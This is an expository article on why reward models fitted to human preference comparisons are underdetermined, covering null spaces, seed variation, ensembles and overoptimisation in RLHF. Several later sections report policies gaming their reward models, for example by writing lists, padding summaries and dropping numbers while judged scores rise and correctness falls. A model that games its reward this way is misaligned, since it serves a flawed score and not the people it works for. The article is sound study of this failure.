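# Unconstrained directions and predictive spread in reward models fitted to human preference data

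## Reward models, and what preference comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model, nearly always a neural network, gives a numerical score to a prompt and a response. Developers of language models train it to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgement, which is too slow and costly to collect for every output. They can use the scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to choose among several finished responses.

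Reward models are trained on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. This data constrains how a model scores the kinds of differences that occur in the compared pairs, but it may not constrain how the model scores other kinds. Many settings of the model's parameters can then fit the data equally well and still rank new responses differently. A developer who trains one reward model gets only one of those settings, and its accuracy on familiar kinds of comparisons does not show how the others would have ranked an unusual response.

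Statisticians call a parameter partially identified when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of values. Some differences between these values are harmless because no use of the reward model depends on them, but others can change which answer a user gets.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Training normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that a person who sees responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x prefers y₁ with probability

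σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The formula depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two rewards. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 2 means a probability of 0.88, and a margin of 4 means 0.98. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of the formula, which assumes that a person perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the probability of picking a response is the logistic function of the margin.

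For a record in which a person preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and training minimises its average over all records. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as starting from a language model, adding a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and then adjusting the parameters.

If training changes only that last layer, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the network computes for prompt x and response y. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. This case is simple enough to work through by hand.

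Suppose there are just two features, correctness and length. Raters have compared many pairs, and in every pair one response is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the other, so the feature difference is always (1, 1). The raters chose the longer, more correct response 88% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the training margin is 2, which happens whenever the two weights add to 2.

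In a new pair, the first response is one unit more correct than the second but three units shorter, a difference of (1, −3).

| Weights (correctness, length) | Margin on training pairs | Probability on training pairs | Margin on new pair | Probability on new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | −6 | 0.002 |

The setting (2, 0) rewards only correctness, and (0, 2) rewards only length. The two features always rise together in the training pairs, so all three settings have the same loss. On the new pair, they give widely different predictions of which response is better.

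### Using the scores

In best-of-n, the simpler use, a developer draws n responses from the policy (the language model whose outputs the reward model scores) and keeps the highest-scoring one. If two candidates differ by (1, −3), the developer keeps the short correct one under the setting (2, 0) and the long one under the other two settings.

In reinforcement learning the developer changes the policy itself. The objective is to maximise

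E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the policy it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the basis of their own method:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

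So the policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If β is 1 and two responses start out equally likely but differ in reward by 2, the one with the higher reward ends up with 88% of their combined probability.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only near the outputs it learned from. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model itself, and that it helps less when the preference data did not come from π_ref, as is usual. They also want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever the reward model is right. Best-of-n also departs from the starting policy, but the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

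### Constants and scale

Adding a number C(x), which can differ between prompts, to every reward for the prompt x doesn't change the loss, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt and C(x) cancels from the margin. It doesn't affect best-of-n selection either, since all n candidates share the prompt. In KL-penalised training, it multiplies every response's weight by the same amount, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Rafailov and colleagues state as lemmas that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

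This freedom is harmless for one reward model but can cause problems when a developer combines several. For example, suppose model A scores two responses to the same prompt 1 and 0, and model B scores them 10 and 12. A cautious developer who keeps the lower of the two scores for each response gets 1 and 0, and picks the first. Subtracting 11 from both of B's scores changes none of B's predicted preferences, but the lower scores become −1 and 0, so the developer picks the second response instead. Averaging the two models' scores would give the same choice before and after the subtraction, but minimums and medians depend on these arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls all the models towards the same zero point.

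Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not affect best-of-n, because the order of the candidates stays the same. It does affect KL-penalised training, because doubling r in the formula for the best policy is the same as halving β. In the case above, with two equally likely responses and a margin of 2, doubling the rewards raises the probability of the better-scoring response from 88% to 98%. A policy trained on inflated rewards drifts further from its starting point than the developer intended.

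Whether the comparisons determine the scale depends on how consistent the raters are. In the two-feature example they do, because weights of (2, 2) would predict that raters pick the longer, more correct response 98% of the time, and they did so only 88% of the time. If the raters had been unanimous, the loss would have kept falling as the weights grew, without ever reaching a minimum. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is a general property of the logistic loss on data that a model can separate perfectly. The scale of the result then depends on when training stops. The same is true for a network large enough to get every training pair right.

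Richer models of the rater can bring the scale problem back. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) covers models that learn both a reward and a noise level for each response. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine their shared scale. The paper's remedy is to also collect labels for the probability that a response clears each of two absolute quality thresholds.

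Some training algorithms remove the scale instead. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zeng and colleagues list as a current method, draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels any multiplier common to all the rewards.

### What the data leave open and what a use can tolerate

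Constants and scale are two examples of what data can leave undetermined about a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition for when such ambiguity is acceptable. Let f map a reward function to the data it would generate, and let g map it to whatever the developer wants from it, such as a policy or a ranking. With unlimited data, a sound learning method ends at some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), where R* is the true reward. The remaining ambiguity is acceptable for the developer's purpose if every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R*).

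In the two-feature example, f returns the sum of the weights, because only the sum affects the training comparisons. If the developer only wants to rank responses that differ by (2, 2), g depends on the same sum, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the ranking. If the developer wants to rank the new pair, g is the sign of (correctness weight − 3 × length weight). The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) then give the same f but different g.

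Skalse and colleagues study sequential decision problems, in which a learner compares trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their total reward. They show that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise, over all possible fragments of trajectories, determine the reward completely except on transitions that can never happen. Counterintuitively, noiseless comparisons by a perfectly consistent rater are less informative, and always leave at least the scale undetermined. The reason is the same as for the unanimous raters above: the rate at which people make mistakes carries information about how large the difference in reward is. The result depends heavily on having the exact preference probability for every pair and on human error following the assumed formula.

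The main problem is sparse data rather than the Bradley-Terry model itself. If people compared every item with every other, what remained undetermined would be nearly harmless. Real preference data cover a tiny part of the possible comparisons, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) claims only that comparisons identify reward differences up to normalisation, and only on the range of comparisons that the data cover. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the exact condition for a unique fit. If each item has an arrow to every item that beat it at least once, the fit is unique, up to a constant, when the arrows lead from any item to any other. For language models, where the prompts and responses are always new, the condition is looser. Two scores can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons link the items or their features.

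Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a finite data set can determine. But they remark that when people use a reward model in situations very different from those it learned in, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

### The null space

In a linear reward model, changing the weights by v changes the margin of training pair i by dᵢ · v, where dᵢ is the pair's feature difference. If dᵢ · v = 0 for every training pair, every margin stays the same, and so does the loss. Such a v is an unconstrained direction, and these directions together make up the null space. A direction that changes at least one training margin is constrained.

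In the example, every training difference is (1, 1), so the fit depends only on the sum of the two weights. Moving the weights along (1, 1) changes that sum, but moving them along (1, −1) keeps it at 2 and leaves the fit unchanged. The null space is the line of multiples of (1, −1), and the three settings in the table all lie on a line parallel to it.

An unconstrained direction v affects the prediction for a new pair with difference d only if d · v is not zero. Suppose the model had a third feature, the length of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this feature's difference is zero in every pair, whether training or new. The training data therefore leave its weight unconstrained, but changing the weight only adds a per-prompt constant to the reward, which doesn't affect any choice. The direction (1, −1) does affect the prediction for the new pair with difference (1,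 −3), because their dot product is 4.

Real models leave far more directions unconstrained. Liu and colleagues report that the last layer receives 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Each comparison can constrain at most one new direction, so a few thousand comparisons cannot determine even the last layer of such a model. Developers usually train the whole network. The helpfulness reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, had between 220 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from about 22,000 comparisons. The counting argument also applies to small changes around a fitted network, though the set of equally good settings there is curved rather than flat.

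More comparisons of the same kind, even a million more pairs that differ by (1, 1), would not shrink the null space. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for another source of ambiguity, the rater's attention. Ordinary preference labels cannot separate what a rater values from what the rater noticed, and adding a prior, a larger reward model, or more such labels does not solve this without further assumptions.

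A few comparisons of another kind can constrain this direction. Ten pairs that differ by (1, −1) would be enough if raters split evenly on them.

### Predictive spread

If many settings fit equally well, measuring how much their predictions vary requires knowing which settings are plausible. The data can't determine this along an unconstrained direction, so it has to come from a prior, a distribution assumed before using the data.

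Take the unconstrained direction at unit length, (1, −1)/√2, and let the weights be

w = (1, 1) + t · (1, −1)/√2,

where t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On a training pair the margin is 2 for every t, so the spread is zero. On the new pair the margin is −2 + (4/√2)t, or −2 + 2.83t. Its mean is −2 and its standard deviation is 2.83. The margin is positive whenever t exceeds 0.71, which has a probability of about 24%. The best single guess is still that the longer response wins, but the sign is open.

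Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over t gives the short correct response about a 27% chance of being preferred, while the single setting (1, 1) gives it 12%. A developer who relies only on the fitted weights gets a more confident prediction than the data support.

When data are limited, constrained directions also add some spread, but it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. With the same unit-variance prior, a standard approximation puts the standard deviation along (1, 1)/√2 at about 0.21 after 100 comparisons and about 0.02 after 10,000. Along (1, −1)/√2 it is 1 in both cases. After 100 comparisons, the constrained direction adds about 0.09 to the variance of the new pair's margin, and the unconstrained direction adds 8. The ten evenly split comparisons from above would reduce the standard deviation of that margin from 2.83 to roughly 1.2, and the chance that it is positive from 24%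 to about 4%.

The 24% depends on the prior chosen for the unconstrained direction, so it isn't a finding about the raters. If that prior had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the chance of a positive margin would be 36%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 8%. No number of comparisons that differ by (1, 1) could distinguish these priors. The data do determine where the spread is zero and where it is not. The spread is nonzero for the new pair because its margin depends on something the comparisons never tested.

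The spread must also be measured on the margin between two responses to the same prompt, rather than on a single score. If prompt length were a third feature with an equally wide prior on its weight, every individual score would vary a lot, including those in the training pairs, but that variation would not affect any choice between responses.

### What training puts into the gap

Developers normally train a reward model by gradient descent, which returns one parameter setting rather than samples from a prior. The preference data don't determine that setting's component in the null space, so something else must.

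The gradient of the loss for one comparison is a multiple of that comparison's feature difference. In the example, every gradient is therefore a multiple of (1, 1), so training moves the weights only along (1, 1) until they sum to 2. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), which rewards only correctness, and one that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2), which rewards only length. The three runs used the same data, loss and algorithm, but they ended at different weights because training never changes the component along (1, −1).

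This holds for linear models in general. Gunasekar and colleagues show, for losses such as the squared error, that gradient descent stays within the starting point plus combinations of the data vectors, and ends at the perfect fit closest to where it began. The first part of the argument depends only on the direction of the gradients, so it also applies to the Bradley-Terry loss. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the same observation for linear regression: the initialisation sets the component that the data do not constrain, and gradient descent does not change it. If the starting weights in the example come from a normal distribution with unit variance in each coordinate, that distribution acts as the prior, and a large number of training runs reproduces exactly the spread computed above, including the standard deviation of 2.83.

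The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam and similar optimisers divide each coordinate's step by a running measure of that coordinate's past gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove that such methods and gradient descent can reach different perfect fits from the same starting point. They construct a deliberately extreme classification problem in which gradient descent makes no errors on new data and the adaptive methods do about as badly as guessing.

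Changing the units of length in the two-feature example shows the effect. If the units are a third of the size, the training pairs differ by (1, 3) and the new pair by (1, −9), although the responses are the same. Gradient descent from zero now ends at (0.2, 0.6) and gives the new pair a margin of −5.2 instead of −2. Adam from zero takes equal steps in both coordinates, ends at (0.5, 0.5), and gives a margin of −4. All three solutions fit the training pairs perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about an optimiser's bias is incomplete until one specifies how the model's parameters and features are scaled.

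Most training also includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The data counteract this pull along constrained directions but not along unconstrained ones, so the unconstrained component of the weights shrinks exponentially towards zero. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed that in linear networks the component outside the span of the training inputs stays constant without decay, while even a tiny amount of decay makes training end at the smallest weights that fit. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a corresponding result for regression with a small penalty on the weights, in which gradient descent ends close to the smallest fit wherever it starts. AdamW, the version of Adam that Zeng and colleagues call the default for training and aligning language models, applies the decay separately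 from the rescaled gradient step, but the decay still shrinks unconstrained components.

Krogh and Hertz write that the training set holds no information that could help to choose among the perfect fits. In the linear case, the fit with the smallest weights is the best choice on average, but this assumes some view of what the true weights are likely to be. For non-linear networks, they offer no proof and suggest only that Ockham would have approved of the simplest solution.

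In Bayesian terms, weight decay corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero. Training with it finds the peak of the posterior, the distribution that results from combining that prior with the data, but not its width. In the example, the peak lies close to (1, 1), and the posterior is as wide as the prior along (1, −1). If ten developers start from different random points and train for long enough with weight decay, they will all arrive near (1, 1), and their reward models will all score the long response about 2 higher than the short correct one. They agree because they used the same penalty, even though none of their comparisons bears on which of those two responses is better.

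## Twenty-five reward models with equal accuracy and different choices

Unlike the ten developers' linear models, deep networks normally end at different weights when two training runs differ only in their random seed (the number that sets, for example, the starting weights and the order of the examples). The two networks can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In 2023 a group at Google measured how much this matters for reward models by training the same ones many times.

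### Underspecification

The group took its method from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but the developer reserves them for testing.

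D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the average duration of an infection. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the duration. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, just as the data in the two-weight example determine only a sum. For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 per day with infections lasting 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with infections lasting 10 days. The paper shows two such pairs of values that match the same early counts but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

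Nobody can write down the set of equally good settings for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by retraining the network with new seeds and testing each copy on unusual inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They call this a conservative test because a small number of seeds produces only some of the models that fit the data.

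For language they used BERT, an early Google language model. They pretrained it five times, teaching it to fill in missing words in a large body of general text, and then fine-tuned each version 20 times, which means training it further on a particular task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all the models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the models varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between their guesses and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so the pretraining seed still had an effect after fine-tuning on identical examples.

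*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses the closely related term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same input.

### The design

Eisenstein and colleagues, who included D'Amour and Heller, applied this design to reward models. They pretrained T5, another Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, and 225 in all.

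The first task, TL;DR, was to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The second, Helpfulness, was to judge an assistant's replies in a conversation. Both used human preference data. The third task was to judge whether a news article supports a given summary of it. Its training labels applied to single texts rather than comparisons between texts, so it tests less directly what preference data leave undetermined.

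The pretraining seed fixed both the starting weights and the sample of web text. No run completed a full pass through the corpus, so models with different pretraining seeds were also trained on different text. Comparing these seeds therefore mixes the effects of initialisation and text sample.

On held-out data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate (mean and standard deviation, in per cent):

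| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Reward models can be equally accurate and still make different choices. Two models that are each right on 71.4% of comparisons could disagree on as many as 57% of them, if they never got the same comparison wrong.

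### Different choices from the same candidates

Eisenstein and colleagues then gave pairs of reward models the same n responses from a policy and recorded how often both picked the same one. These are the rates for TL;DR with the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Candidates (n) | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
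| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

With 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs picked different summaries 60% of the time and different Helpfulness responses 56% of the time. Greater size didn't increase agreement much. On TL;DR, the 220-million-parameter models were less accurate than the 3-billion-parameter ones but agreed slightly more often (45%).

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because it matters little which summary a model picks when the best two are nearly equal. The scores that other reward models give the chosen response are a better measure of the damage. For TL;DR at the largest size, a single random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 16 scored 2.45 under the model that picked it, 2.26 under models with the same pretraining seed and 2.02 under models with a different one. The gain over a random summary was therefore about 89% as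 large under models with the same seed as under the picking model, and about 76% as large under models with a different seed. These shares are almost the same with 2 candidates and with 64. Within this range, each model overstates its gains by a fairly steady proportion, and other models still score its choices higher than a random summary.

That confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 models learned from the same comparisons. It does show that models from the same pretraining run share errors, since they score the responses the others choose too highly.

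Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. They interpret this as the policy moving toward summaries whose ranking the preference data no longer determine. That is probably right, but part of the fall may occur because a heavily trained policy tends to write similar summaries each time, and two reward models will agree less often on how to rank five summaries that are nearly identical.

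### What averaging gained

If reward models err in different ways, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five models. In the first kind, the models differed in their pretraining seeds. In the second, they shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data, scored the responses. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this larger model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

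On TL;DR, with 64 candidates and 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. On Helpfulness, with 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. Using different pretraining seeds helped roughly as much as a fourfold increase in model size would. Five averaged 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0% on TL;DR, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum, usually did slightly worse than the plain average.

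The benefit was much larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move further from its starting point. The next table shows the judge's average score for Helpfulness policies trained against the smallest reward models, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting policy.

| β | Single model | Same pretraining seed, averaged | Different pretraining seeds, averaged |
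|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three columns hardly differ. As the penalty weakens, policies trained against single reward models overoptimise first. Their reward from the model used in training keeps rising while the judge's score collapses. Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With larger reward models, the judge's scores for policies trained against these ensembles kept improving over the whole range that Eisenstein and colleagues tried.

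The judge is a weak point of the experiment because it agreed with human raters on only 79.5% of held-out TL;DR comparisons and 71.5% of Helpfulness ones. It was also trained on the same data as the models under test, so it may have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models, though on Helpfulness its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's.

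### A tiny average error and a bad policy

The single models in the table had about the same held-out accuracy as the models in the ensembles, but policies trained against the single models failed sooner. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) examines the general relation between a reward model's error and the policy it produces. It evaluates the policy by its regret, the gap between its true reward and that of the best possible policy.

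They prove that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret, provided that the data give every possible action in every situation some probability. But the rarer the rarest action is, the smaller the error has to be. For any fixed error above zero, a reward model can stay within that error and still have an optimal policy with high regret if the data hardly ever cover the behaviour of some bad policy. They show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for departing from the starting policy.

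The penalty may not help, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reward model correctly scores every response to a prompt at 0, except for one bad response that it scores at 2. The starting policy produces that response once in a million times, so the model's average error over the starting policy's outputs is two millionths, and no realistic test set would contain the bad response. If β is 0.1, a value that Eisenstein and colleagues also used, the best policy multiplies the bad response's probability by e^(2/0.1), or about 485 million, before normalising. It then produces that response 99.8% of the time.

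Best-of-n is much safer here. The reward model can only select the bad response if it is among the candidates, so with 16 candidates the risk is at most 16 in a million. Best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was before. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-n did.

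The theorems cover worst cases, so they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces such a reward model. They also don't imply that two equally accurate models will fail differently, since every model in an ensemble could overrate the same rare response.

### Errors that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against the average score of an ensemble of the 770-million-parameter reward models, which had different pretraining seeds. Even with this ensemble, the trained policies showed five recurring behaviors that they had picked up during reinforcement learning.

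On Helpfulness, policies began to write their answers as lists. The share of lists rose from about 8% in the preference data, where it was similar for preferred and rejected responses, to roughly 50% for the ensemble and three of its five members. On TL;DR, summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. On the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

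Their explanation relies on earlier findings that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between two labels but can agree with unjustified confidence far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy's outputs far from that data, where, on this account, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other methods of estimating uncertainty have the same weakness if they ignore distance from the data.

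D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which helps to test this. A failure is structural when the training data favour the wrong rule, so every model that fits well will have the same defect. In an underspecified failure, the data don't determine which rule a model learns, so retrained models should behave differently from one another.

The explanation fits the longer and more heavily copied summaries well. In the TL;DR data, raters preferred responses that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so any model that fits the data tends to reward both. The data provide little evidence about summaries twice the usual length. Raters might well have tired of them, but every model in the ensemble extrapolated the trend. A new seed could not change this, because the trend was in the comparisons and the models all tended to extrapolate it.

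The short news summaries need no such explanation. Even a perfect measure of factual consistency would give a brief, vague summary a high score, because such a summary contains little that could be false. The mistake was to reward consistency alone, and a more varied ensemble would not have fixed that.

Lists are the hardest case to explain because preferred and rejected responses used them equally often, so the data show no simple preference for lists that the models could have learned. Raters may still have preferred a list when the two responses were otherwise alike, which equal overall rates can hide. The models' tendency to score lists higher may instead have come from pretraining, since all five were pretrained on samples of the same web corpus. Only three members reached the 50% level. If the other two gave lists less of an advantage, this error was partly visible as disagreement,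 and the average still favored lists because the majority did. The evidence for this is weak, because each member was used to train its own policy and some of the difference may come from those runs.

The models can share these biases even as their rank correlation falls. Late in training, all five summaries that a policy writes for a prompt are long. A shared bias toward length raises all five scores without changing their order, so the ranking reflects only the remaining differences, on which the models disagree. Rank correlation among one policy's outputs therefore cannot detect errors that the policy has already fully exploited.

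### Later evidence from larger models

Accuracy has been a better guide for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark, where most tasks require picking the one correct response out of four. Benchmark accuracy tracked best-of-n results closely. In reinforcement learning, policies could do much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model, so choosing the highest scorer on the benchmark was risky. These results don't contradict the earlier experiment, because Malik and colleagues compared good reward models with bad ones, while Eisenstein and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy. Models with nearly equal averages on the benchmark can also have very different profiles. Two reward models from the developer Skywork average 75.5% and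 75.3%, but score 46.3% and 37.5% on following precise instructions.

Even perfect accuracy is not enough for training. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), one reward model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters learned less from it than from less accurate reward models that separated the outputs more clearly. The perfectly accurate reward model would have been ideal for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

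Later work has also strengthened the finding that pretraining affects reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some built on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama. They used the reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and freedom. In one case, the same developer had used the same preference data to train both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model.

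Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. More preference data can therefore narrow the gap, but the amount needed depends on which base models are compared.

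These results concern one-word answers, which are unlike most of what reward models score. They also compare model families, which differ in size, architecture and training text as well as seed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* comes closer to testing seeds alone. In its 2025 experiment, ten reward models shared one frozen 2-billion-parameter network, and their scores differed widely. None of these studies pretrained the same large model several times, so they don't show how much the pretraining seed matters above 3 billion parameters.

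Using more varied models has not removed the limits of averaging either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average verdict of four separately pretrained language models from different families, including the Qwen model itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the four judges answered a written question about each solution and had not learned from preference data.

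## Ensembles built on one pretrained model, and the errors all members share

Most developers of reward models cannot afford to pretrain five language models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, so they usually build an ensemble from a single pretrained model. The developer copies it several times, gives each copy a new output layer with random weights, trains all the copies on the same preference data, and treats differences between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. These differences are useful only if they are largest for the responses that the copies score wrongly.

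A common starting point can prevent that. If training changes only the output layer, each member scores a response as wⱼ · φ(x, y), with its own weights wⱼ but the same features φ. Suppose the pretrained network computes almost the same features for a correct proof and for one with a subtle mistake. The difference d between their features is then close to zero, and so is wⱼ · d for any weights of ordinary size. Every member therefore gives the two proofs nearly the same score, and adding more members doesn't change this. Training the whole network relaxes this limit because each member can change its features, but all members still start from the same ones.

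### Bootstrap ensembles of one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of this kind on human comparisons of summaries. They started from small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained every layer. The members differed in their randomly initialized output layers and in their data. For each member, a coin flip set each comparison's weight to 2 or 0, so each member learned from a different random half of the comparisons. This is a form of bootstrapping.

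The aim was to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Raters often disagree about which of two summaries is better, and more data will not change this (aleatoric uncertainty). A model may also have been trained on too few similar comparisons, which more data would fix (epistemic uncertainty). If every member gives the first summary a 50% chance of being preferred, the ensemble predicts that raters are split. If half the members give it 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the members disagree, and new labels could show which half is right.

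Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which comparisons people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096. One rule chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. Another used the scores of one member picked at random, and a third chose the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, without using the ensemble. Across five training runs, none of the rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than choosing comparisons at random.

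This could have happened because disagreement predicted error poorly, because the selection rules used it badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full data set and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each prediction was from the first model's. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Larger networks did slightly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

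The averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. Calibration is measured across a group of predictions, so it gives little indication of whether disagreement between members can identify the bad ones within that group.

The correlation may even overstate how well the ensemble's disagreement tracks its errors. The model that supplied the "true" probabilities was probably built on the same pretrained network as the ensemble. If so, any error they both inherited from that network counted as correct, and a comparison with human judgments would have shown extra errors that the disagreement did not track.

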